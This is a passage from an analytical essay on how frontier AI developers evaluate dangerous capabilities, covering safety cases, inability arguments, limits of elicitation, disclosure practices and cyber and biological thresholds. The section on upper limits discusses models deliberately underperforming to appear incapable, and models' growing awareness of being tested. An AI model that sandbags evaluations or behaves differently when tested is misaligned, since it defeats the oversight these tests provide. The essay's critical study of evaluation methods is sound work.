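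To save effort, the template has developers test at least the easiest risk models. The rationale is that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for AI as for people. Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 may complicate this, because experts seemed to get more out of the model than less specialised users did.

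The case is weakest on novel attacks. "Conventional or novel" covers every possible attack by definition, but nobody can list the novel ones. The template therefore relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case and, if necessary, taking the model offline. That plan responds to harm but doesn't show that the model is unable to cause it. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer reacts, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. They call completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

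The template dates from November 2024, when an inability argument was plausible for most models. In cybersecurity, that argument is no longer plausible for the strongest models, which can now complete simulated attacks on whole networks. A developer would have to argue from safeguards instead. Inability still matters at the higher biological threshold, where Anthropic's argument relies on its models' poor judgement and lack of original ideas.

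Researchers have since looked for better ways to challenge such arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist for cyber inability cases. It warns against circular reasoning, such as relying on a test whose designers assumed that AI lacked the ability in question. It also warns against words that change meaning within an argument, for instance if "uplift" is defined more strictly in the main claim than in the claims supporting it. Gupta and colleagues' term "material uplift" would cause this problem in a claim about a whole attack, because help with a single stage could satisfy it.

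*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends inability arguments to AI systems that manipulate people. It distinguishes direct evidence, which comes from having the model try the dangerous task, from indirect evidence, which shows that the model lacks a skill the task is assumed to require, such as planning. Indirect evidence supports an inability argument only if every route to the goal requires that skill.

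Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases should be called safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that a safety case in aviation or nuclear power follows a system from design to retirement, while AI safety cases mostly ask whether a finished model misbehaves in tests. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they passed tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do. They also fault Goemans and colleagues' template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two.

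The criticism of the missing argument is fair, and evidence from earlier in development, such as what a developer removed from the training data, would strengthen most cases. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers design a wing to carry a known load, and nobody designs a language model's knowledge of virology in that sense. Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, so they would still need tests even with a fuller record of development.

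### Can any test set an upper limit?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that the whole approach is mistaken because a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but never that it has no more. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws, which greatly understated its ability. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several.

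A further objection applies especially to evaluations that break a task into steps. A model that narrowly fails every step when each is tested separately might look safe, even though a small improvement would let it pass them all. It might improve that much just by learning from examples in the conversation.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for human misuse, where evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. Evaluators might manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safeguards and the ability to train it further. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download. Success is also much more plausible when the attackers are amateurs than when they are states. Even with this narrower standard, Barnett and Thiergart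 think current evaluations fall short and are very likely to miss important routes.

Defenders of inability arguments mostly reply by narrowing the claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to measure what a model can do with about as much extra work as a motivated attacker would put in. This is a more reasonable target than the model's absolute limit, but the paper accepts that further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators continue until further effort brings little gain, and set pass marks low enough to leave a margin for later discoveries. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, that margin would have had to cover a fourteenfold improvement.

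All of these replies assume that the model is trying to do well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates. On this account, working harder to draw out the model's abilities doesn't solve the problem, but a more discerning evaluator might. Goemans and colleagues considered deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of 2024 and not very relevant to misuse. That view is harder to defend now, because recent system cards report that models are becoming more aware of being tested, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

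Because of this objection, evaluators can't claim to have proved a model safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Evaluators can still make the weaker claim that specified attackers with specified resources probably couldn't use the model to cause harm by specified routes. To do so, they must have written down the attackers and the routes, because otherwise it isn't clear what the testers failed to find. This is the strongest reason to prefer a breakdown for negative conclusions.

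The burden of proof is also disputed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to give "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Good probing may be enough if regulators have to prove danger, but developers who have to prove safety need something like a safety case, with all its difficulties.

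### What developers disclose and promise

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence of doing any. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had reached or passed expert level on most of the public benchmarks. One benchmark asked models to find errors that its designers had planted in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

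Ho and Berg could say little about the other evaluations because the developers had described them so briefly. For one trial, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That threshold makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't say in the system card whether they could.

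Their conclusion is a good example of a modest, defensible claim. They found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the evidence too limited to rule it out, and judged Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards as a precaution. To say "we can't rule this out", a developer needs only one plausible route that its tests haven't ruled out, not a complete list of routes.

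Omitting a basic test condition from a report can change what the result appears to mean. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared several models on questions about hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar accuracy on the knowledge questions (70–75%), but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. These models are old, but the lesson still applies. A report that gave only the compliance rates would make o1 look much less capable than it was, and anyone who got around its safeguards would still have access to its knowledge.

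Evaluators could combine the two approaches by adding whatever red-teamers discover to the risk model. SaferAI looked for promises to do this when it rated twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table shows the best score on each relevant criterion.

| Commitment | Best score | Developers with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risk models for each type of risk | 50% | Meta, xAI |
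| Define a precise method for risk modelling | 50% | Meta |
| Have outsiders review the risk models | 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| Search internally for unknown risks | 10% | Amazon, G42, Nvidia |
| Have outsiders search for unknown risks | 10% | Amazon |
| Feed red-teaming findings into risk models | 10% | Nvidia |

The other eleven developers scored zero on the last criterion. If a red-teamer found a new route to harm, these developers' written commitments would not require anyone to add it to the list of things to test.

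The ratings cover what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic scored zero for open-ended searches, although its system cards describe expert red-teaming. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. Its criteria come from a risk management scheme by some of the same people, so they unsurprisingly favour formal risk models. None of this explains why companies make almost no promises to use what red-teamers find.

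### What governments ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for both approaches. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should model how serious risks could arise and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the standards agency NIST issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in January 2025. The draft also combines descriptions of likely threats with red-teaming.

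California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that the law penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, not for falling below a shared standard. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks, but not for biology

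*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Wilber Sean Anterola and colleagues, July 2026) seeks minimum thresholds that outsiders could check and every developer could share. Its motivating case is from April 2026, when OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had reached its "High" cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy required no formal response because it had no cyber threshold.

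For cyberattacks, they propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, under fixed conditions and in a number of attempts chosen in advance. To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail, so one complete attack is still enough.

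That may be reasonable, because one complete attack proves that an attack is possible and is hard to dispute. But the number of attempts needs to be fixed, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate that such a model could do about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. They chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the figures as illustrative. They sensibly don't make the threshold depend on these figures, so a critic who rejects all of them still has to account for the completed attack.

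They tried the same method on biology and concluded that they couldn't set a threshold. For cyberattacks, analysts can correct a bad estimate using records of how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three numbers are guesses. There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. To support a threshold, a test would have to cover the whole sequence, be hard enough that models don't already pass it, and have been validated by people outside the company that made it. No existing test meets all three conditions.

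Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole sequence, and they show why a decision rule also needs a statement of uncertainty. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under a limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the true ratio is below 2.

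The paper does outline a possible biological threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and the threshold would count only gains at the stages that now hold attackers back. Anterola and colleagues reason that gains at other stages would leave the overall chance of success unchanged. Their multiplication rule supports this only if attackers already get through those stages nearly every time. Models' very high scores on questions about the early stages don't show that people nearly always succeed at them.

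The decision not to publish a number is easier to defend than most numbers would have been. Developers can also learn from it what evidence is missing, namely estimates for the hardest stages and a test that several companies accept and that covers the whole sequence.

### How much of a tree is safe to publish?

A detailed attack tree for a biological weapon would help an attacker, especially with values on the leaves, because it would show the easiest route. The results of open-ended probing can be just as sensitive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them entirely, which is one of several reasons nobody can tell whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Because of secrecy, outsiders still can't settle some of the disputes about the mathematics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

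But much of the information a sceptic needs isn't dangerous to publish. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, yet they found that system cards often left out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores, the methods used to get a model's best performance and who did the red-teaming. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials, though publishing these counts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

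An attack tree has an advantage here because evaluators can divide it by level. They can publish the assumed attacker, the broad stages, the decision rule and the uncertainty, and show the leaves only to vetted reviewers. With open-ended probing, most of the evidence is in the conversations. A developer can publish how many people took part and for how long, but to know what the participants covered, a reader has to see the questions or rely on someone else's account.

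STREAM and the outside critique of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 decision propose much the same compromise for sensitive details. An independent body sees them, and the public report includes that body's statement. This would work for either approach, but its value depends on how free the body is to disagree. SaferAI's ratings are discouraging here, because none of the twelve frameworks includes a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators find.
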